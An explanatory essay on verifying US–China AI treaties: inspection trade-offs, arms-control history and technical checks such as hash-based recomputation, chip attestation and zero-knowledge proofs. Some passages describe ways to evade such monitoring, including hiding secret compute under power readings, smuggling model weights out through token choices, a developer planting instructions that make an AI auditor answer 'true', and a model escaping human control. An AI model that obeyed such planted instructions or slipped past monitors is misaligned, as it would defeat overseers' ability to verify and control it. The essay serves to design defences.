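Their model has two states. One of them could secretly develop a new weapon, and the other offers it concessions for not doing so. In each period, the state under inspection keeps the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth of a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of cheating produces the weapon | 0.2 |
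| τ | Chance per period that the other side detects cheating that has not yet succeeded | To be calculated |
| k | Cost of one period of cheating | 0.1 |
| S | What the two states together gain from having the deal | 1 |
| W | What the cheat can expect once it has the weapon | W − V is 3 or 4 |
| V | What the cheat can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon | (see W) |

The formula compares keeping the deal with cheating for one period. A state that keeps the deal can expect at most V + S, because the other side can offer it no more than the whole gain from the deal. A state that cheats spends k on the attempt. With probability λ it gets the weapon, worth W. With probability (1 − λ)τ it fails and the other side catches it, which leaves it with V. Otherwise it fails undetected and the deal continues. Cancelling the terms common to both choices gives the formula. The left side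 is the benefit of the deal that a cheating state expects to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying.

With the example's values, the left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ. If the weapon would improve the cheat's position by 3, the right side is 0.44, so a detection rate of about 36 per cent per period is enough to deter cheating. If the improvement is 4, the right side is 0.62 and the required detection rate rises to about 61 per cent.

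| Gain from the weapon (W − V) | Detection needed per period | Is a deal possible if the host accepts at most 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | Yes |
| 3 | 36% | Yes |
| 4 | 61% | No |
| 5 | 86% | No |

If satellites and spies can already detect cheating well enough, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If not, the state that might cheat has to let the other side inspect it.

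### The limit on access

The last column of the table depends on a second condition. Inspectors may learn where a country's defences are weak, which improves their own government's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, that government would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The host foresees this and refuses to grant that much access. Formally, the condition is that the total value the two sides have to divide must be at least as large as the sum of what the inspecting state could get by exploiting its access and what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming.

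Suppose that detection above 50 per cent requires access that the rival would exploit. A deal over the weapon worth 3 survives, because 36 per cent is enough. A deal over the weapon worth 4 fails, although both states would be better off with it. Any inspections strict enough to deter cheating would be too revealing for the host. (The example is simplified. In the full model, inspections also change what each side would get from a conflict, and so can change S and V.)

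Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit on access, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. That result assumes that periods are short, so cheating rarely succeeds before the other side can react. If λ were 0.4 instead of 0.2, even certain detection would not protect the deal over the weapon worth 3. The assumption matters for AI because a large data centre could break a low ceiling within hours. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to prevent this, and continuous monitoring reveals much more about the inspected side.

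In their model, Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitors never raise a false alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be penalized anyway. Evidence about training runs is often ambiguous, so an AI treaty would probably have more trouble with false alarms than a limit on battleships did.

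### What rivals have refused to show

Between the world wars, the great naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" because it would soon hear of any new battleship. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor. Conscription gave a country trained reserves, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The powers knew that inspections could help, because the Allies had imposed them on Germany after the First World War, though Germany still trained pilots secretly in the Soviet Union.

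Britain would not accept such inspections at home because they would have exposed its military weakness. The Admiralty admitted that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Inspections would also have shown the French that Britain could not keep its promise to help defend France against Germany.

Two similar Cold War proposals to limit nuclear forces had different outcomes. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and other nuclear forces, with extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix to their paper that American officials did not really want the inspections either, partly because Soviet visitors might learn about the design of American warheads. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile forces without inspections. By then satellites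 could reliably count launchers but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited silos and submarines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that arms treaties from SALT I to New START also forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring.

Better satellites may not be the whole explanation. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, which gave it another reason to refuse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives more weight to a change in the missiles, which had become easier to tell apart from space rockets.

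The INF Treaty of 1987 covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

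The final treaty allowed several kinds of inspection, but it allowed permanent monitoring at only one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers developed a scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's canister, so inspectors could tell the two apart without learning much else. But Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

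Politics mattered as much as the scanner. Soviet leaders had come to believe their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff warned that foreigners would "see all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. The Soviet Union had also accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where they did not threaten its military secrets, so its earlier refusals were not simply a matter of principle. American offers could also be misleading, because the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would reject them.

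Senior American officials took Iraq's secrecy about Saddam Hussein's security as evidence that it was hiding weapons. His government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, especially at his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization. That agency had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

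Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspections, and Iraq and the United States would have avoided the 2003 war. The second claim is less convincing than the first, because Iraq let inspectors into presidential sites in the months before the invasion and the United States invaded anyway.

### Three inspections or seven

Secrecy also helped to prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. American analysts thought the Soviets mainly worried that inspectors would collect information useful for choosing targets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither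 number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification. Its members tried to negotiate one in the 1990s, but American drug companies lobbied against it to protect their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet germ-weapons programme which finds that the US government passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia even after discovering the programme, primarily to protect secrets in its own biodefence work. The negotiations collapsed in 2001. Daley adds that members also disagreed over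 export controls, so secrecy was only part of the reason.

### Telling military from civilian AI

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe explain this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see. They classified 24 weapons technologies by these variables and compared the attempts to limit them.

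| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits at first without inspections | Warships: limits without inspections |
| **Military uses hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons: almost no limits on building them |

Nuclear inspectors have to look closely because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but they see few secrets unrelated to nuclear work. When West German officials discussed inspections with the United States in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in their nuclear industry and did not mention wider military risks.

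Anti-satellite weapons are a case where both variables are unfavourable. Over three rounds of failed talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the planned US Space Shuttle in a ban, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspectors might obtain could "create an unacceptable risk".

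This last group is the "dead zone". Vaynman and Volpe also place AI there and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Their data support a weaker conclusion. AI was not one of the 24 technologies, and their rules excluded technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve other weapons, which is close to how they describe AI. Their conclusion also concerns military applications. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to install the necessary equipment.

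Coe and Vaynman mention that rivals can avoid having to tell military and civilian uses apart by restricting both. In the 1920s the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of deciding which factories were preparing for war, but they would have lost their lorries and tractors too. A ceiling on all large training runs would work the same way and harm civilians less. It would not solve the problem of disclosure, since inspectors would still have to examine data centres that do secret work.

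Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build. A ban on AI-driven attacks against power grids, for example, would require no access to data centres. But other states could respond only after the damage was done, so this approach would be little help against a model that had escaped human control.

### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

A data centre is easier to find than a germ-weapons laboratory, but it may hold as many unrelated secrets, because one cluster can train a commercial model and analyse intelligence on the same day. The table shows what a rival might learn from ordinary requests. It draws on Daley and on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which warns about exposing security systems and hardware flaws.

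| Inspectors ask for | To check | A rival might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Whether the site could exceed the limit | How much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis |
| Network layout | Whether the chips can work on one large run | Bottlenecks that an attacker could exploit |
| Records of use | Whether the chips did the declared work | Which sites support military or intelligence work |
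| Training code and data | What a run was for | Methods worth copying |
| A tour of the building | Whether the declaration is accurate | Security systems and weak points |

Chip counts alone could be sensitive for China. A full register with serial numbers would show the United States how well its export controls were working and might help it trace smuggled chips back to their sellers. China, like Britain in the 1930s, might refuse inspections to hide a shortage, even if it had no forbidden training runs to conceal. American developers have more to lose from requests for code and data, because their unreleased models are ahead of China's.

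How well secrets are protected also depends on who does the inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets it learns during inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes an inspecting body that would pass everything it received or produced, including inspection results, to both the United States and China. This would reassure each country that the inspectors were not hiding evidence from it, but it would also give China anything the inspectors recorded in the United States, and vice versa.

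Inspectors need less access if the ceiling is high, because they don't have to account for everything the chips do. Governments could go further and copy SALT I by limiting only what satellites can see. For instance, a treaty might cap the number of data centres above 100 megawatts without requiring either side to disclose what it trains there. Neither side would need to admit inspectors, but the cap would also restrict ordinary services, and developers could still train dangerous models in the permitted data centres.

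Another option is to keep secrets out of the places inspectors visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations.

### How better monitoring can make a deal harder

Better sensors and software could let inspectors learn more about compliance from the same access, but Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, warns that they would also let a rival learn more about everything else. Even monthly totals of the computing done at a site could help a rival work out how often a laboratory runs large experiments and when its next model is due, if the rival combined a year of them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research. The rival could also keep the data and analyse them again with more capable AI, so the host has to worry about what later analysis might reveal.

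Daley argues that this can start a feedback loop:

1. The host fears what its rival could infer and provides less data.
2. The missing data leave more doubt about whether the host is complying.
3. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the host's fear.

Suppose a deal needs a detection rate of 61 per cent, and the host accepts access that allows only 50 per cent. Better analysis of the same data might raise the rate to 65 per cent and make the deal possible. But if the host, to protect other secrets, then withholds so much data that the rate falls to 45 per cent, detection falls even further short of what the deal needs. The outcome depends on whether the new tools reveal more about compliance or about those other secrets.

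The third step has a precedent in the debate over nuclear tests. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed that this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity unnoticed, and both could cite real science. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite hidden data centres, scattered training runs or more efficient methods. Some of these objections would be valid. But Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, so they might not accept any realistic standard of proof.

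Vaynman (2021) concluded in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that using AI to monitor treaties would make agreements less likely. The inspecting state would want to keep its algorithms secret, so the host could not tell what they extracted from the data. Human inspectors pose a milder version of this problem. A host can decide where they go and even confiscate their notes, but it can't control where they look or check what they remember.

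But technology has also made agreements easier. Satellites removed the need for some inspections, and the INF scanner succeeded because it collected so little information. The loop Daley describes is therefore a risk rather than a general rule, and nobody has tested it in negotiations over AI. Daley wants engineers to design monitors that separate proof of compliance from other information. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new tools could do this.

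Even a treaty that limits nothing could be hard to agree on. Daley gives the example of an agreement in which each side declares training runs above a certain size and lets the other monitor them, so that neither is taken by surprise. He thinks it could appeal to both the United States and China if they expect any lead to be small and temporary. A country that expected a decisive and lasting lead would have no reason to give its rival this warning.

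### Why a regulator can ask for more

A national regulator has a much easier task because it does not work for a military rival of the companies it inspects. If it finds that a data centre is vulnerable to sabotage, it has good reason to help fix the problem. The limit on access in Coe and Vaynman's model therefore mostly does not apply.

Under domestic law, the regulator can also compel a company to accept inspections that leave it worse off. In the model, the host can expel inspectors at any time, so a deal has to leave it better off than no deal.

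Companies still have reasons to worry. An official might leak a training method or later take a job with a competitor. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but a prosecution would not make the method secret again. The government might also misuse its access by taking a model for military work the developer opposes or helping a politically friendly competitor.

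Foreign spies could also steal secrets from the regulator. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email account of the US commerce secretary, whose department would house the regulator under all three proposals before Congress. An agency that kept copies of every developer's code and security plans would be a more valuable target than any one developer. The regulator could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material at each developer's premises and leaving it there.

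A company that tolerates inspectors from its own government may still lobby against foreign ones, as the American drug companies did. Such lobbying doesn't necessarily rule out a treaty. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, but the convention still includes inspections.

### Does espionage make inspections cheaper?

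Rivals already learn a good deal about each other's AI from spies, hackers and satellites, so inspections might harm a state's security less than governments fear. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this objection in two ways. In the model, the harm depends on how much the rival learns beyond what it already knows, and a state with good spies needs less help from inspectors to detect cheating. Vaynman similarly argues that a state gives away little by listing a military base as an inspection site once commercial satellites have photographed it.

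In AI, the objection is strongest for the location and size of large data centres. Epoch AI has published an estimate of the number of chips at Huawei's site in Horinger, so an inspector who counted them would mainly correct that estimate. Chinese developers that publish their model weights have also already made public part of what an inspector might steal.

The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting unreleased model weights from theft and to test them in a government facility. This shows that theft is a serious concern, but not that it is already common. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported suggest that at least some Chinese companies did not have the weights, since they would have had much less reason to collect millions of answers if they did.

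Espionage is also less reliable than inspection. A stolen document may be out of date or a deliberate fake, so a rival would benefit from seeing the real equipment even if its spies had already described it. Governments also don't know which of their secrets rivals have stolen. A government that believes its secrets are safe will demand major concessions in return for access, even if rivals already have those secrets.

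Rivals can do without inspections where espionage works well enough. They need inspectors most at guarded sites whose purpose they cannot discover from outside. These are often the sites where an inspector would learn the most. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem by allowing close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A similar AI agreement would open commercial data centres to inspectors and leave military data centres closed. Each side would have to rely on its spies to find out what AI systems the other's armed forces were training.

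## Can a state prove compliance without giving away secrets?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States wants proof that no Chinese run has exceeded the limit, and China wants to provide it without revealing anything about its models, data or training methods. China asks the United States for the same proof, and American developers also worry about revealing their secrets.

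Daley calls the necessary property "filterability". Evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else an inspector might learn, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The inspectors' promise to ignore secrets they come across is not enough. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring of AI data centres can meet this standard against a determined state.

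Most of the proposed methods use hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Anyone who later receives a file can recompute its hash and see whether it matches, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer that hands over hashes of its records during a training run therefore can't alter the records afterwards without being caught, and its rival learns nothing about their contents.

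| Method | What the inspectors learn | What they and the host must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by chips | Which program ran, identified by its hash | The chip's maker and the chip's secret key | Possibly new chips |
| Recomputing samples | Whether the declared records are true | Guards, seals and simple optical parts | A few per cent of the run's computing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether one agreed statement is true | The mathematics and the proof software | With existing methods, roughly 2,000 times the original computing for running a model and 500,000 times for training one |
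| Inspections with agreed limits | Whatever the visitors can see | The visitors' discretion | Staff time and interruptions |

### Chips that sign their own records

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's hash and signs the hash with the key. Inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's list and compare the hash with that of a program both sides have approved. The chip can also encrypt the data it is working on, so even the data centre's owner cannot read it. Cloud companies already sell this combination as "confidential computing".

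The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated how this could work for AI. They inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing each other the data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach widely today. But he would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

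Attacks on earlier products support his caution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several successful attacks on SGX, Intel's version of the technology. In one, Plundervolt, researchers extracted secrets by lowering the processor's voltage until it made mistakes. A state that owns the building also controls its power supply. Nvidia's version for the H100 is also better suited to checking work on a single chip than to checking a frontier training run on thousands.

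A more basic difficulty is that both sides would have to trust the chip's maker. China would have to trust keys installed by an American company, and the United States would be unlikely to accept keys installed by Huawei. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes a sabotage technique that changes only the impurities in a chip's silicon, which even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore advises engineers to give up on jointly trusted chips and let each side check the other's work independently.

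### Recomputing part of a training run

The following example adapts Cankaya's procedure to training and uses a storage method from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

A developer declares a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the treaty's ceiling. The run will train a model with 405 billion weights in a million steps, each of which adjusts all the weights. On 16,384 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, each step takes about six seconds and the whole run takes 71 days.

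1. Before the run, the developer gives the inspectors hashes of its program, its training data and the starting weights. It also has to prove that those weights are random numbers, since a half-trained model would conceal earlier work.
2. After every step, the developer hands over a hash of the new weights. Taps on the cables between the servers separately hash the data passing through, which makes it harder to invent records of a run that never happened.
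3. The two sides choose steps to check at random. Each picks a secret number and gives the other its hash. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them to select a step, so neither side can steer the choice. Over the whole run they select 3,000 steps, or one about every 34 minutes.
4. The developer always keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes and cover about ten minutes. When the draw selects a step, it copies everything needed to repeat that step into a guarded room in the data centre.
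5. The room contains three computer systems with no outside connections except a few controlled links. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party supplies the last. Each system checks the files against the hashes and repeats the step.
6. The systems work out how much compute a step takes and multiply it by the number of steps. If all three agree, they release a short message, such as "records match, total below limit". If they disagree, they release nothing and the two governments investigate.

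If the developer had falsified one step in every thousand, a sample of 3,000 steps would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the sampled steps takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the original run. Each of the three systems could do that in about three and a half days with 1,000 H100s.

These systems would themselves need powerful AI chips that one side or the other distrusts. Cankaya proposes putting a much simpler trusted device in charge of those chips. The device gives the chips the inputs for a step but not the result the developer claimed, so a sabotaged chip could not fake a matching result.

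The repeated step has to produce exactly the same numbers as the original. This is difficult because AI chips round their results, so the same sum can come out slightly differently if a chip adds the terms in a different order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. They estimate a total slowdown of 2 to 10 per cent for a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. But that estimate excludes a common way of splitting a model's layers among several chips. With current software, forcing a fixed order in that setup would reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

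Cankaya and Harack disagree about where to put the trusted computers. Harack would bring the secret files to a new, neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Cankaya would keep the files in the host's building, so that no confidential data leave it, even encrypted. But under Cankaya's plan, a country with dozens of large data centres would have to guard dozens of rooms, each containing a rival's computer with access to the country's model weights.

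### What else were the chips doing?

Recomputation can show that the declared run took place as described, but the same chips might also have done other work. Inspectors could try to detect that work from the chips' electricity use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia A100s and found that inspectors can learn little from power readings alone. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format and the data, and the host controls both. A host can cheat by doing the declared work in the way that uses the least energy and using the energy saved for secret work.

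At peak speed, the chips in the example could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 71 days. The next table applies the A100 results to these chips, assuming H100s behave like A100s.

| Evidence | Hidden work, as a share of peak capacity | Hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | Up to 116% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Power readings alone, schedule designed to cheat | At least 41% | 4 × 10²⁵ |
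| Power readings, recomputation and the tightest restrictions | Up to 5.9% | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The first figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. With power readings alone, inspectors could not rule out a second run above the treaty's ceiling. With recomputation and the restrictions added, they could comfortably rule one out. Even then, the hidden work could reach about six times the Scher draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

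A cheat also has to get the results of secret work out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter on the fibre to the inspectors gives the host a copy of the signal, so the host can check that the device sends nothing else. The device also delays and reorders the data centre's traffic to stop anyone from hiding a message in its timing.

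The largest remaining gap is in the answers that the data centre sends to customers. A model's choice of words could carry a hidden message of roughly a tenth of a bit per token, because recomputation has to allow for small rounding differences. At that rate, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips in under three days. Exact recomputation would close most of the gap.

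### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer expresses its calculation as a very long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate values with hashes. The checker, or a random process that neither side controls, then sets challenges that a false set of values would almost certainly fail. The correct answers reveal nothing about the values, so the rival's computers would never have to handle the developer's weights.

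The proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Cankaya cites the zkLLM system, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The same chip could do the processing in less than half a second, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long.

Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed to check a model in use. A hundred A100s could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If inspectors chose the answers at random and every proof succeeded, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of that day's answers broke the rules.

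Training is harder because it is a long chain of calculations, each depending on the last. Baker and colleagues estimate that existing methods add about 500,000 times the original computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this overhead. In their design, the developer repeats a sampled step on its own chips and proves only that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the hashes and what the network taps recorded.

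Their figure of 2 to 10 per cent is not directly comparable with Baker's estimate, because it covers only the slowdown during training and leaves out the overhead of the proofs. They have not yet built the whole system. The design covers only "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. It would need one extension to work for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only a fraction of their weights at a time, and another to cover reinforcement learning.

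### Inspections with agreed limits

Governments already have ways to let inspectors check a secret site without seeing everything in it. A country facing a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that American inspectors under the INF Treaty stayed outside the Soviet missile factory and X-rayed only containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors at an AI data center could similarly count racks, check seals and test cable speeds with every screen switched off.

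Engineers have also built instruments that limit what inspectors learn. One of these, CIVET, analyses the radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies a similar idea to software. An AI auditor reads a developer's private files and answers the inspectors' questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits, roughly the paper's limit for a session. The auditor could check for things that a hash can't reveal, such as whether the training data included a banned subject. But it runs on the kind of secure hardware that Harack would not trust with state secrets, and a dishonest developer might hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to answer "true".

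### When small disclosures add up

Eighty bits per session is tiny compared with a model's weights, but even one bit can be valuable if it answers the right question, such as whether a site does work for the navy. Small disclosures also add up. A thousand sessions could release 80,000 bits, or ten kilobytes, enough for a few pages of text about a training method.

Daley therefore wants the technical body that runs the inspections to test what a rival could learn by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other sources. He also wants it to limit how long anyone may keep the data. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. The result is encouraging for those tasks, but Daley points out that it does not show a whole inspection system could contain its leaks against a state adversary.

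Privacy would also be weakest during a dispute. A failed check might mean cheating, but it could also come from faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. To show that it hadn't cheated, the host might have to give the inspectors much more than the hashes. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how much the host must disclose at each stage of an investigation. They would also need to limit the number of failed checks, because a computer sabotaged to fail checks could leak one bit with each failure.

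None of these methods covers chips that the host never declared, so a treaty would still depend on tracking chips and searching for hidden sites.

### How soon could they be ready?

| System | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Available now | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Demonstration of a network tap that sends only hashes | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
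| Secure processor added to existing AI chips | Under two years to design and test one version | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | About three years to a usable proof of concept | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| A more complete and robust set of tools | "A few years" | Harack |
| New chips designed for verification | Six to ten years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

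Most of these estimates come from people who want the systems built, and engineers often underestimate how long new security hardware will take. Even after a successful demonstration, both governments would need much more time to attack the equipment, repair it and install it in every large data centre. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, as some people expect, governments could rely on inspections and perhaps some network taps, but probably not on zero-knowledge proofs or new chips.

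Governments could start testing ways to verify compliance before they agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas for detecting nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted many of them. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can begin before a treaty, though he thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

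### Could national regulators use the tools first?

A national regulator could adopt several of these tools sooner, because a company is a weaker adversary than a state. A company usually doesn't make its own chips, and its managers can go to prison for falsifying records. Confidential computing would often be secure enough against a company. The compute thresholds in California and the EU depend on developers' own figures, which a regulator could check by recomputing a sample of each large training run.

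The law already lets a regulator read a company's files, but confidential computing would also let the regulator keep its own tests secret. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The regulator could run the test without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the questions.

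*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to try out checks that a later treaty might need. It rates video inspections of data centres as relatively well established, along with independent audits of whether exporters have vetted their customers.

Such trials would show what the tools cost and how often they raise false alarms, but would be a weaker test of whether the tools could withstand a government that controls the building, the staff and perhaps the chip factory. China would also have little reason to trust equipment that only Americans had designed and tested. Daley suggests that each country begin with its own exercises, in which government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists measure what the systems detect and what they leak.

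## Should national law or a treaty come first?

The simplest reason to begin with national law is that a government can test inspection tools on its own developers at any time, but needs a rival government's consent to use them abroad. The main reason to begin with a treaty is that companies and legislators resist burdens that their rivals don't face.

### Starting at home

National law would also prepare a country for a treaty. A government that already registered large clusters and required logs of big training runs could declare both soon after signing, and its inspectors would know what to look for. Fist and colleagues want the US government to build up its own expertise and speed up work on verification now. They chose measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.

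Restraint at home can show good faith. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But the gesture can also fail. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and waited a year and a half for the United States to do the same, but it did not.

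China could make such a gesture too. Thorbecke argues that Beijing should demand more of its industry if it wants to help set global rules. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. A law requiring such reports would improve safety, but it would be a weak signal to the United States because China would not be giving up anything that worries Washington.

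The Carnegie Endowment expects the most important decisions to be made within each country. It thinks each can reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, while talks help them learn about each other's safety practices. Acting alone works for measures that benefit the country that adopts them, such as protecting model weights from theft, but it works less well for a limit on training, because a country that stops alone can delay frontier development only until its rival catches up.

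### Starting with a deal

In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq argues that the United States and China should sign a deal before anyone regulates AI. Laiq compares their rivalry to a nuclear arms race in which private laboratories compete to build the bombs.

American politics gives some support to putting a treaty first. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones, which then included China. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026) describes similar resistance to rules on AI. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary model reviews, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that AI rules would help China gain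 superiority.

Companies that cite competition with China as a reason to oppose limits might not welcome a treaty, because it would take away their best argument and they would still lose money from slower development. American negotiators would also be in a weak position without a domestic law, since they could not promise an accurate list of training runs if no agency had the power to compile one. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, while an ordinary bill needs at most 60 of the 100 senators. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48.

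### Laws that tighten together

The two approaches could also advance together. A national law might impose a loose limit immediately and a tighter one when a rival passes a matching law. Suppose an American law lets a developer's largest training run grow threefold a year, but only 1.5-fold once China has such a law. Over three years, the loose limit allows 27-fold growth and the tight one about 3.4-fold. The United States would slow down substantially only if China did too, which removes most of the risk of moving first.

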